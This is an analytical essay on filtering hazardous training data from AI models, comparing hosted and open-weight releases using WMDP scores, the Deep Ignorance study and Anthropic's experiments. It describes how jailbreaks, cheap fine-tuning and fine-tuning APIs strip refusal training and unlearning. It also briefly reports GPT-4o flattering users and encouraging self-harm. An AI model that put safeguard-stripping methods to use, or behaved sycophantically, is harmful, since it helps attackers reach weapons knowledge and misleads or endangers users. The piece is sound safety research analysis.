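# Is filtering hazardous training data worth its cost? How the answer differs for open-weight and hosted AI models

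## What hazard filtering is, and which safeguards each form of release leaves in place

Hazard filtering is the removal of text about dangerous subjects, mostly hacking and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, from an AI model's training data so that the model does not learn them. Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Methods for engineering viral vectors, for instance, are used in gene therapy but could also help someone build a more harmful virus. Filtering can therefore make a model less useful to people with legitimate purposes. Developers have other ways to stop a model from helping an attacker, but how many remain depends on how they release the model. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface for other software). With an open-weight model, anyone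 can download the parameters, run them and change them.

### How knowledge gets into a model, and how a filter keeps it out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the stage that takes the most computation, the model receives text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The company Reflection pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The finished weights hold the regularities that improved the predictions, rather than a library of documents. If the training data included virology papers, those regularities include a good deal of virology.

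Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of data, often to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The case for filtering starts from evidence, cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later.

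Developers who filter rarely explain how, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main experiment on filtering for open-weight models, describes its method in unusual detail. The software first checks every document for keywords such as "pathogen". The list has about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post of the same name by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training set. A small text classifier then scores the rest for hazardous content and removes those above a threshold.

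The second step, a classifier, reduces how much harmless text is removed along with the hazardous text. In the final portion of the training data, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut that to 4.96%. The classifier step took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, so the filter's main drawback is the loss of useful text.

That loss depends on which knowledge the developer removes. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) grades knowledge by hazard, from general biology at the safe end to a recipe for smallpox at the other. Expert virology and reverse genetics, the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence, fall in between. The paper proposes removing this middle band to put the recipe out of reach, but most of the legitimate experts work in that band.

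### Safeguards that leave the training data alone

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in its weights. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal, can access that knowledge. Refusal training can also keep ordinary users from getting help with harmless requests. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

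Unlearning is training meant to remove or suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. The method that Li and colleagues built shows how it works. It minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term applies to hazardous text. It pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading) in a direction that represents ignorance. The researchers find that direction by prompting the model once as a novice in the subject and once as an expert, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. The retain term applies to ordinary text and penalises any change from the original model's activations. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

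On Zephyr-7B, a small model, this method lowered accuracy on the test's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, so the method also removed knowledge it was not meant to remove.

A classifier safeguard is a separate model that screens a hosted model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. The developer can also monitor accounts for misuse, ban offenders, and withdraw the model. These measures run on the developer's servers and don't change the model itself.

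Filtering differs from all of these because a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. Its own weakness is retrieval, which means giving a model information in its prompt or through search instead of relying on what it learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can make good use of hazardous text once someone puts it in the prompt.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale with seven. Four release arrangements matter for filtering.

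In the most familiar form of release, users send requests to a hosted app or API and see only the answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies training data, and the developer produces a customised version on its own servers and keeps the weights. Vetted access gives checked users, such as biosecurity researchers, abilities withheld from the public. To remedy the side effects of unlearning, Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. Vetted access requires the developer to verify who its customers are and what they intend. Finally, some developers release weights for download, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4.

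If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the model can become something close to an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Filtering a hosted model is partly a precaution against such theft.

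The table shows what happens to each safeguard under each form of release. Stolen and downloadable weights share a column because anyone with a copy can do the same things with it, however they got it.

| Safeguard | Hosted app or API | Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | Vetted access | Downloadable or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard filtering | Works: the weights lack the knowledge, though retrieval can supply it | Removable if a customer trains the missing text back in; the developer can inspect the data | Works against approved users too, unless the developer gives them the knowledge another way | Works at first; removable by anyone who pays to retrain the knowledge |
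| Refusal training | Works, but jailbreaks get around it | Removable with a small set of training examples | Removable: the developer can relax it on purpose | Removable at very low cost |
| Unlearning | Works: a jailbreak finds little to extract | Removable by retraining, but the developer can unlearn again before serving the model | Does not exist if the developer serves the original model | Removable within several hundred training steps |
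| Classifier safeguard | Works: it runs on the developer's servers | Works on requests and answers; disguised training data is harder to catch | Works, or the developer loosens it for approved uses | Does not exist unless the person running the model chooses to run it |
| Account monitoring | Works: every request passes through the developer | Works, and covers training data as well | Works, and matters more because other safeguards are looser | Does not exist: there are no accounts |
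| Withdrawal of the model | Works: the developer can patch it, roll it back or switch it off | Works: customised versions sit on the same servers | Works, for a single user if need be | Does not exist: copies stay in circulation |

The last column is the best documented. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can delist a model, which stops casual users, but motivated users will find a copy elsewhere.

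Lermen and colleagues undid refusal training in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computation, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). That model is old, but the method does not depend on its age. Unlearning holds up somewhat better, but still poorly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside testers attack them. Li and colleagues state that their own method does not prevent relearning in open models.

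Tamper resistance is how well a protection holds when someone changes the model's weights. The relearning cost is the amount of data and computation needed to train filtered knowledge back into a model. No filter can rule out relearning, since someone with enough of the right text can always teach the model what it missed. The *Singapore Consensus* still ranks curating training data among the best available protections for models that users can modify. It gives the *Deep Ignorance* experiment as an example, but adds that nobody yet knows which kinds of capability the approach works for.

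Hosted models are less protected when customers can fine-tune them. The *MAIAM* paper also describes how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's refusal training through its fine-tuning API, without access to the weights. Customers of such a service can do some of what they could do with a downloaded model, but the developer still sees their data and requests and can cut off their access.

### WMDP, and what a multiple-choice score can show

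Testing whether a filter worked requires questions about dangerous knowledge, and publishing those questions could spread that knowledge. To avoid this, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with four options per question. Specialists wrote questions about the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and about closely related topics, and other specialists removed anything sensitive. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

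The researchers ran one direct check of whether the public questions are a good stand-in for more sensitive knowledge. They tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones each time. This is decent evidence that models have and lose the two kinds of knowledge together, at least when the models are small and that unlearning method is used.

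A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does little better than guessing probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker from memory, though it might still retrieve that knowledge from outside sources. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

High scores can also come partly from shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore made a stricter subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. If an unfiltered model scores 50% on the full test, that score may greatly overstate its knowledge, which also makes it harder to judge from raw scores how much a filter helps.

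The test does little to distinguish between models that score near the top. Human experts score 60.5% on the biology part, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models. Amazon's hosted Nova Premier scored 84% in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). The gap of about two points should not be taken as a difference in danger, and the score does not reflect whether anyone can strip a model's safeguards.

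The spread of high-scoring models affects marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and sources already allow. One more unfiltered model may add little risk when several like it are already in circulation, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small additions can accumulate.

It is hard to tell from a model's test scores how much it would help someone make a weapon, but one serious laboratory study has tried to measure this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with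 6.6% of the internet-only group.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to detect a modest effect, but some results hint at one. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the steps. A pooled estimate made after the fact puts the AI group's advantage on a typical task at about 1.4-fold (range 0.74 to 2.62).

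By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, because computer-based tasks don't require novices to handle pipettes or deal with contaminated cultures. The laboratory result is also dated. It shows that models with strong scores did not turn beginners into virologists in mid-2025, but today's models are much stronger. When judging filters, WMDP is therefore most useful for its original purpose, measuring hazardous knowledge. A drop from 80% to near chance means that a body of knowledge is gone from the weights. Other evidence is needed to judge how much harm that prevents and how long the knowledge stays gone once an attacker starts retraining the model.

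### The question

Filtering training data takes computation and removes some useful text, and these direct effects are the same whether the developer hosts the model or releases its weights. The protection a filter adds depends on the other safeguards in place. On a hosted model, an attacker also has to get past refusals, classifiers and account monitoring, and the developer can end the attempt by switching the model off, so a filter may add only a little. Once the weights are public or stolen, most of those safeguards are gone or easy to remove, and the effort needed to teach the model the missing knowledge may be the main obstacle left inside the model. For which releases, if any, is the added protection worth what legitimate users lose?

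## The case against filtering hosted models

Anthropic, which hosts its Claude models on its own servers, considered filtering hazardous training data as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was the wrong fit. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, explained why in a post on X that other researchers were debating in the first half of 2026. He acknowledges filtering's main advantage, that people who jailbreak or steal a model gain little if it never learned the subject.

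A filter probably has to remove a lot of text to make much difference. When Anthropic removed only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models' abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Wei doesn't explain why, but much of the relevant skill is probably ordinary laboratory science, and a capable model may work out some of the missing parts from the rest. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but probably only if the filter removed a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not convinced that the lower weapons risk would justify that loss.

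Wei also expects retrieval to weaken filters further. Models increasingly do their own research with search and other tools, so it matters less what they remember. Anthropic tried filtering "this kind of data as well", in his words, but did not get enough assurance from it. (It is unclear whether he means search results or training examples.)

Anthropic chose classifier safeguards instead, partly because they are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. The company estimates in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it can often adjust them within one to ten days. To change what a filter removes, a developer has to pretrain the model again.

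Wei limits his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He doesn't rule out filtering data on subjects with little dual-use knowledge, such as research on how developers keep control of AI systems they can't trust.

The result also depends on what Anthropic wanted a filter to achieve. The company applies stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. According to one participant in the debate, Wei's question was whether filtering could keep a model below that threshold even when it has tools. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it gives models search and research tools when it tests their hazardous knowledge. This standard is hard for any filter to meet, because if the model can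 find the same material online, removing that knowledge from its weights could barely change the result.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Wei's post contains no figures. The nearest published ones are in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025), in which Anthropic researchers reached a conclusion much more favourable to filtering than Wei's. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on unfiltered data and the other on data without the CBRN documents that a classifier had flagged. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

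They began with six ways of recognising harmful documents. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Two prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more expensive model, with different sets of written rules. Another compared how well two models predicted a document's text, and treated the document as probably harmful if a model specialised in CBRN material predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The two cheapest were a classifier based on word pairs and a search for names from a list of hazardous items.

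To compare the methods, the researchers had Claude write harmful and harmless documents. They scored each classifier from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching harmful documents without flagging harmless ones. Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude over the entire training set would have been too expensive, so the team used the small model, alone and in two combinations.

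Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted model as a second step backfired, and the filtered model did slightly better on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that their synthetic documents were too unlike real training data. A classifier can apparently do very well in testing and still make a poor filter, and the developer may find out only after training a model on the filtered data.

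The small fine-tuned model worked best alone. At the threshold the team chose, it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The researchers call this a 33% relative reduction. Guessing gives 25%, so they count only the accuracy above that level:

Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance

Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance

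Relative reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Without the adjustment, the reduction would be 2.9 / 33.7, or about 9%. The adjustment is reasonable, but 8.7 points is a small base, so small errors in the scores change the percentage a lot. If the two errors are independent, the margins imply a range of roughly 28% to 39%.

Someone who favours filtering can point out that it removed a third of the measurable hazardous knowledge, while the filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and basic biology and chemistry. A developer willing to lose some of that performance could also set a stricter threshold.

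A sceptic can reply that the filtered model kept two thirds of the knowledge, and that the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is below even what O'Brien and colleagues scored on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, and far below the scores of strong open-weight models in 2025. The experiment therefore does not show what the same filter would do to a model with much more of this knowledge. The small effect may also be due more to this filter than to filtering in general, because the *Deep Ignorance* filter brought scores close to chance.

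The finding that nothing useful was lost has a similar weakness. The science questions came from MMLU, a broad knowledge test whose biology and chemistry questions are mostly at school and college level. A filter could leave those answers intact and still remove what a working virologist needs. This may explain why Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that filtering preserved useful abilities, while Wei later concluded that effective filtering would harm science too much. Chen and colleagues also left for future work whether fine-tuning, or hazardous text in the prompt, would restore the lost ability.

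### The details Wei left out

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought the field needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether its filter was a plain blocklist or had several stages. He also wanted to know how the loss of dangerous abilities compared with the loss of related, legitimate knowledge, and whether the tests resembled textbook quizzes or were tasks that experts had designed for models working as agents.

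The answers could change how to interpret Wei's report. A small effect would be unsurprising if Anthropic used a crude blocklist, but it would count heavily against filtering if Anthropic used a careful filter and measured the effect on realistic tasks.

O'Brien stressed the choice of replacement text. His team replaced the documents it flagged with extra general biology text, which prevented most of the damage to harmless biological knowledge. A developer who uses random web pages instead trains the model on less biology overall, and might then blame the filter for a loss that better replacement text would have avoided. Chen and colleagues kept their two training sets equal in size but describe no attempt to replace the removed text with biology in particular.

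Cost doesn't justify the lack of evidence. One participant in the debate estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, a trivial sum for Anthropic. Experiments at that size would still leave doubt about much larger models, and it isn't clear whether filtering becomes more or less effective with scale. Some readers of Wei's post suspect that more capable models will infer what a filter has removed. But in the experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a finer method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective with scale.

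O'Brien himself expects simple filters to struggle with precision. Anthropic accepts in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that controlling what a model knows would protect against misuse more robustly than refusals and classifiers do. But it calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. It has studied removable knowledge modules as an alternative but has not used them in any Claude model. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

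### What developers have filtered from hosted models

Wei's post does not settle whether Anthropic's released models are unfiltered. Another participant in the debate claimed that Anthropic had removed some CBRN material from Claude Opus 4's training data to try to keep the model below the ASL-3 threshold, and that the attempt did not clearly succeed. The description of the training data in Anthropic's system card does not confirm this. It lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but names no hazardous subject. "Classification" could mean a CBRN filter or just a check for low-quality text.

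Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the measures for Opus 4, including classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls for vetted users. It does not list a pretraining filter, so if there was one, Anthropic did not present it as one of the model's main protections.

The test results are only weak evidence of a filter's effect. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, although it did better than that model on long virology tasks. A filter aimed at weapons knowledge could produce this pattern, but so could chance, and Anthropic considers the scoring of these questions unreliable.

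Opus 4 could still help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, whatever hazardous data Anthropic may have removed from its training set. In a small trial, participants had up to two days to draft such a plan. Those who had Opus 4 with its safeguards off scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only basic internet resources. This 2.5-fold advantage was just under the 2.8-fold maximum that Anthropic treats as acceptable, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

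Anthropic's approach looked much the same in 2026. It treats Claude Opus 5, from July, as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, and applies the same ASL-3 protections as it did to the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8. It describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released that September, about as generally as it described that of Opus 4.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic tried something closer to filtering with Opus 5 by deliberately withholding cyber-focused training. Leaving out this extra specialised training is a milder step than removing text from pretraining. The model's hacking skills still improved as its general abilities rose. It found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but it turned its findings into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The first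 result fits Wei's worry that narrow omissions achieve little in a capable model. The second suggests that training choices might still limit the more dangerous step of building working attacks, although the two models may differ in other ways.

At least one developer thought it worth filtering the training data of a hosted model, even though it could also monitor and withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI built CBRN filters for the pretraining of GPT-4o and later reused them for an open-weight model. It is hard to tell how common it is to filter hosted models. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune that AI companies keep their pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

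### The redundancy argument

A much better filter might still add little to a hosted model. One reader of Wei's post reconstructed his point about tools as a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a filter works perfectly. The weights contain no hazardous knowledge, the model has lost nothing useful, and fine-tuning cannot undo the filter.
2. The model can still find hazardous text through search, or receive it in a prompt, and reason about it.
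3. The developer therefore needs a safeguard that works while the model is running, such as training the model not to use what it finds or a classifier that blocks the answer.
4. A safeguard that stops the model from using hazardous text it has found should also stop it from passing on hazardous knowledge it remembers.
5. If the developer has such a safeguard, the filter is unnecessary.

O'Brien and colleagues showed with their own models that filtered models can use the hazardous text they find. The *Deep Ignorance* paper argued in a footnote that an attacker who can already find the text hardly needs a model, because people could use the same search tool directly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) now thinks he relied too heavily on his experience with the chatbots of summer 2025. He writes that he knows how to program, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate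 his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, someone who already has a hazardous protocol could still gain a lot from a model that helps carry it out.

One safeguard can plausibly cover both the information a model retrieves and the information it learned in training. A classifier that screens answers can flag harmful text from either source.

This conclusion holds only if the runtime safeguards are reliable and stay attached to the model. A filter adds more protection when the classifiers are less reliable. As a made-up example, suppose that a filter alone would stop half of all serious attempts at misuse, and that it works independently of the classifiers. If the classifiers stop 990 of every 1,000 attempts, adding the filter stops another 5. If they stop only 600, it stops another 200.

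Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic also chose to have the classifiers on Opus 4 cover only biological weapons at first. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance from a model, because it designed its defences mainly against people who need help over weeks or months.

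A filter and a classifier would not work independently. An attacker skilled enough to fool a classifier may also be good at finding source texts, in which case the filter adds less protection than a calculation assuming independence would show. But the filter also makes the attacker bring in those texts through a prompt or a search, where the developer has a chance to notice them. With an unfiltered model, the attacker can ask in vague or coded terms and let the model supply the specifics. A filter could therefore make some attackers easier for the classifier to detect.

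A hosted model can also lose its safeguards, most clearly when someone steals the weights and runs them without the classifiers. Anthropic believes the vast majority of attackers would find its weights very hard to steal. But it designed its ASL-3 security with non-state attackers in mind, so that security offers less assurance against a government's intelligence service. A state might not need a chatbot's help with weapons, but it could leak the stolen weights or lose control of them.

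An outage could briefly have a similar effect. If the classifiers on answers went down while the model kept responding, Anthropic would regard this as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any question, was available. It expects such failures to be rare. Anthropic also switches off some classifiers on purpose for vetted users. Filtering the training data would still hinder a dishonest customer among them, but it would hinder the honest ones too.

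These exceptions give a filter some value on a hosted model as a backup in case the other safeguards all fail. Whether that is worth a broad loss of biology and chemistry knowledge is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic's answer is defensible if its classifiers and security are as good as it believes. In his reply to Wei, O'Brien suggested that developers could avoid much of the trade-off by offering separate general and specialist models. He also accepted that people can reasonably debate the trade-off for closed models like Claude, but only because those models have other safeguards. On EleutherAI's blog, he and his colleagues similarly write that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when every user reaches the model through interfaces that its developer monitors.

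## The case for filtering open-weight models

O'Brien considers the trade-off debatable only for hosted models. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, enforce classifiers or withdraw the model. Refusal training and unlearning remain, but both tend to leave the hazardous knowledge in the model, where an attacker can easily recover it. Proponents conclude that filtering is one of the few protections that still work after release, because it leaves no such knowledge to recover.

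This conclusion is enough to reject the argument that runtime safeguards make filtering redundant, because someone who downloads a model can run it without them. It doesn't establish that the protection from filtering is strong, or that it justifies the loss of useful text.

### What remains after release

Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for open-weight models into five groups: curating the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing what tampering can bring out, releasing the model in stages, and tracing copies after release. Only the first two change what a downloaded model can do. The other three help a developer decide whether to publish the model, or help researchers trace it afterward.

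People already tamper with open models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These facts show that people strip safeguards when they have a reason to and that they share the results, but not that anyone has used a tampered model to build a weapon.

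One capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. This weakens the objection that most would-be attackers lack the hardware and skill to fine-tune the largest models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that these barriers concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework jointly.

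Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. By that standard, ordinary refusal training provides very little protection. Filtering provides more because, as they put it, "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true, although a user could still train the model to acquire the capability.

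Hidden knowledge is much easier to recover than missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's existing abilities. The model behaves as if an ability were gone, but a little more training removes the wrapper and the ability returns. Tse and colleagues cite leading unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise found that defences which leave harmful knowledge in the weights remain easy to defeat.

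*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, calls filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

These endorsements are not fully independent. Both works cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence, and Stephen Casper, who shares first authorship of that study with O'Brien, is also first author of the paper on open-weight risk and one of the three lead writers of the *Singapore Consensus*. This overlap doesn't make the finding wrong, but much of the agreement comes from one experiment, so the details of that experiment matter.

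### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from dual-use biology papers that Li and colleagues had compiled for their work on unlearning. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers.

The strictest version of the filter used only the list and removed any document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million out of 410 million. On one labelled test set, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

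A second version used the same list for most of the training data and added the classifier for the final portion, which is richer in scientific text. The classifier removed any document with more than about a 1% estimated chance of being hazardous. This cut-off was so low that the filter also removed some clearly harmless documents, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short and a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave.

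The team deliberately filtered too much because it was more concerned about missing hazardous text than about losing harmless text. It considers better precision an engineering problem that developers can solve. It also trained a model on data filtered with a 50% cut-off, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, but left that model out of its main tests. The study therefore shows that removing about 8% of documents can work, but not how much of that removal was necessary.

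Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained each one from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in the final portion of training. The filtered models received as many tokens as the unfiltered one. One training run took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs.

### What the filtered models still knew

Besides the stricter multiple-choice set of 868 questions, the researchers used a second version of the WMDP biology test, with 1,076 questions, that hides the options. They showed the model only the question, calculated the probability it gave each of the four answers, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They adjusted for length because longer answers are otherwise less probable. This version is harder because the model can't compare the options.

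The table gives the scores for the unfiltered model and the two main filtered ones. Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Options hidden, 1,076 questions | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keyword list alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
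| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the final portion | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models do about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden. On the multiple-choice questions, they score 9 to 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. When only accuracy above chance is counted, as Chen and colleagues did, the filters removed nearly all measurable performance with the options hidden but only 42% to 50% on the multiple-choice questions. The claim that filtering brought the models down to chance is therefore true only of the harder test, with hidden options.

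The filtered models may have kept some real knowledge, or they may still be finding clues in the answer options. One of the team's failed experiments suggests that they are finding clues. The researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology text, expecting this to strengthen the protection, but scores on the hazardous questions often rose. False text shouldn't teach true facts, so the models had probably just become better at spotting answers that sound like biology.

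The team also checked whether the filter had merely removed practice material for multiple-choice tests. It gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap between them barely changed.

Filtering did little damage to general abilities. The strictest filter lowered the average score by half a point. The version with the classifier raised it by almost two points, but this isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. Most of the gain came from one reading test, LAMBADA, on which the unfiltered model's score rose almost ten points after the extra multiple-choice practice. LAMBADA scores change too easily to show whether a difference of a point or two in the average is real. Like the tests that Chen and colleagues used, these broad tests are also poor measures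 of expert knowledge.

The biology results are biased in the filter's favour because its keywords came from a collection that includes papers Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP questions. This made the filter unusually well matched to the test. A developer trying to withhold real weapons knowledge would have no such collection and would have to decide what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to make that decision.

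### Resistance to fine-tuning

For comparison, the researchers used circuit breaking, a post-training defence that earlier work had found to be the most tamper-resistant available. In this method, small additions to the model are trained to shift its activations on hazardous text to a direction unrelated to the original one, which disrupts the computation that follows. They are also trained to leave activations on ordinary text unchanged. The researchers also tested a variant trained against deliberate disturbances to the activations.

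As long as nobody changes the weights, filtering and circuit breaking protect about equally well. Models with circuit breaking score lower on the multiple-choice questions, while filtered models score lower when the options are hidden. Each method did better against one of the two types of prompt-based attack tested.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a collection of dual-use papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as existing post-training defences do. Their attack was also longer than those in the ten earlier studies they compared, where the longest run was 3,000 steps.

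The test was also demanding because the attack used the same collection that had supplied the filter's keywords. The attacker in this experiment therefore had close to ideal material, including papers behind the test questions. The collection's close match to those questions had made the filter look good before the attack, and it also made the attack stronger.

Perhaps the most telling result came when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no hostile purpose. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the hazardous knowledge came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so a company could undo circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing. A filtered model has little hazardous knowledge for such training to restore. This is good evidence for the proponents' central distinction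 between suppressing knowledge in a model and keeping it out.

The filtered models did worse against one attack, which directly disturbs a model's internal activations. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would fit the results of the false-biology experiment.

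Withstanding 10,000 steps is a lot of protection compared with circuit breaking, but the 300 million tokens involved are only about 0.06% of what the models saw in training. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They hope that collecting the right text will be a bigger obstacle for attackers.

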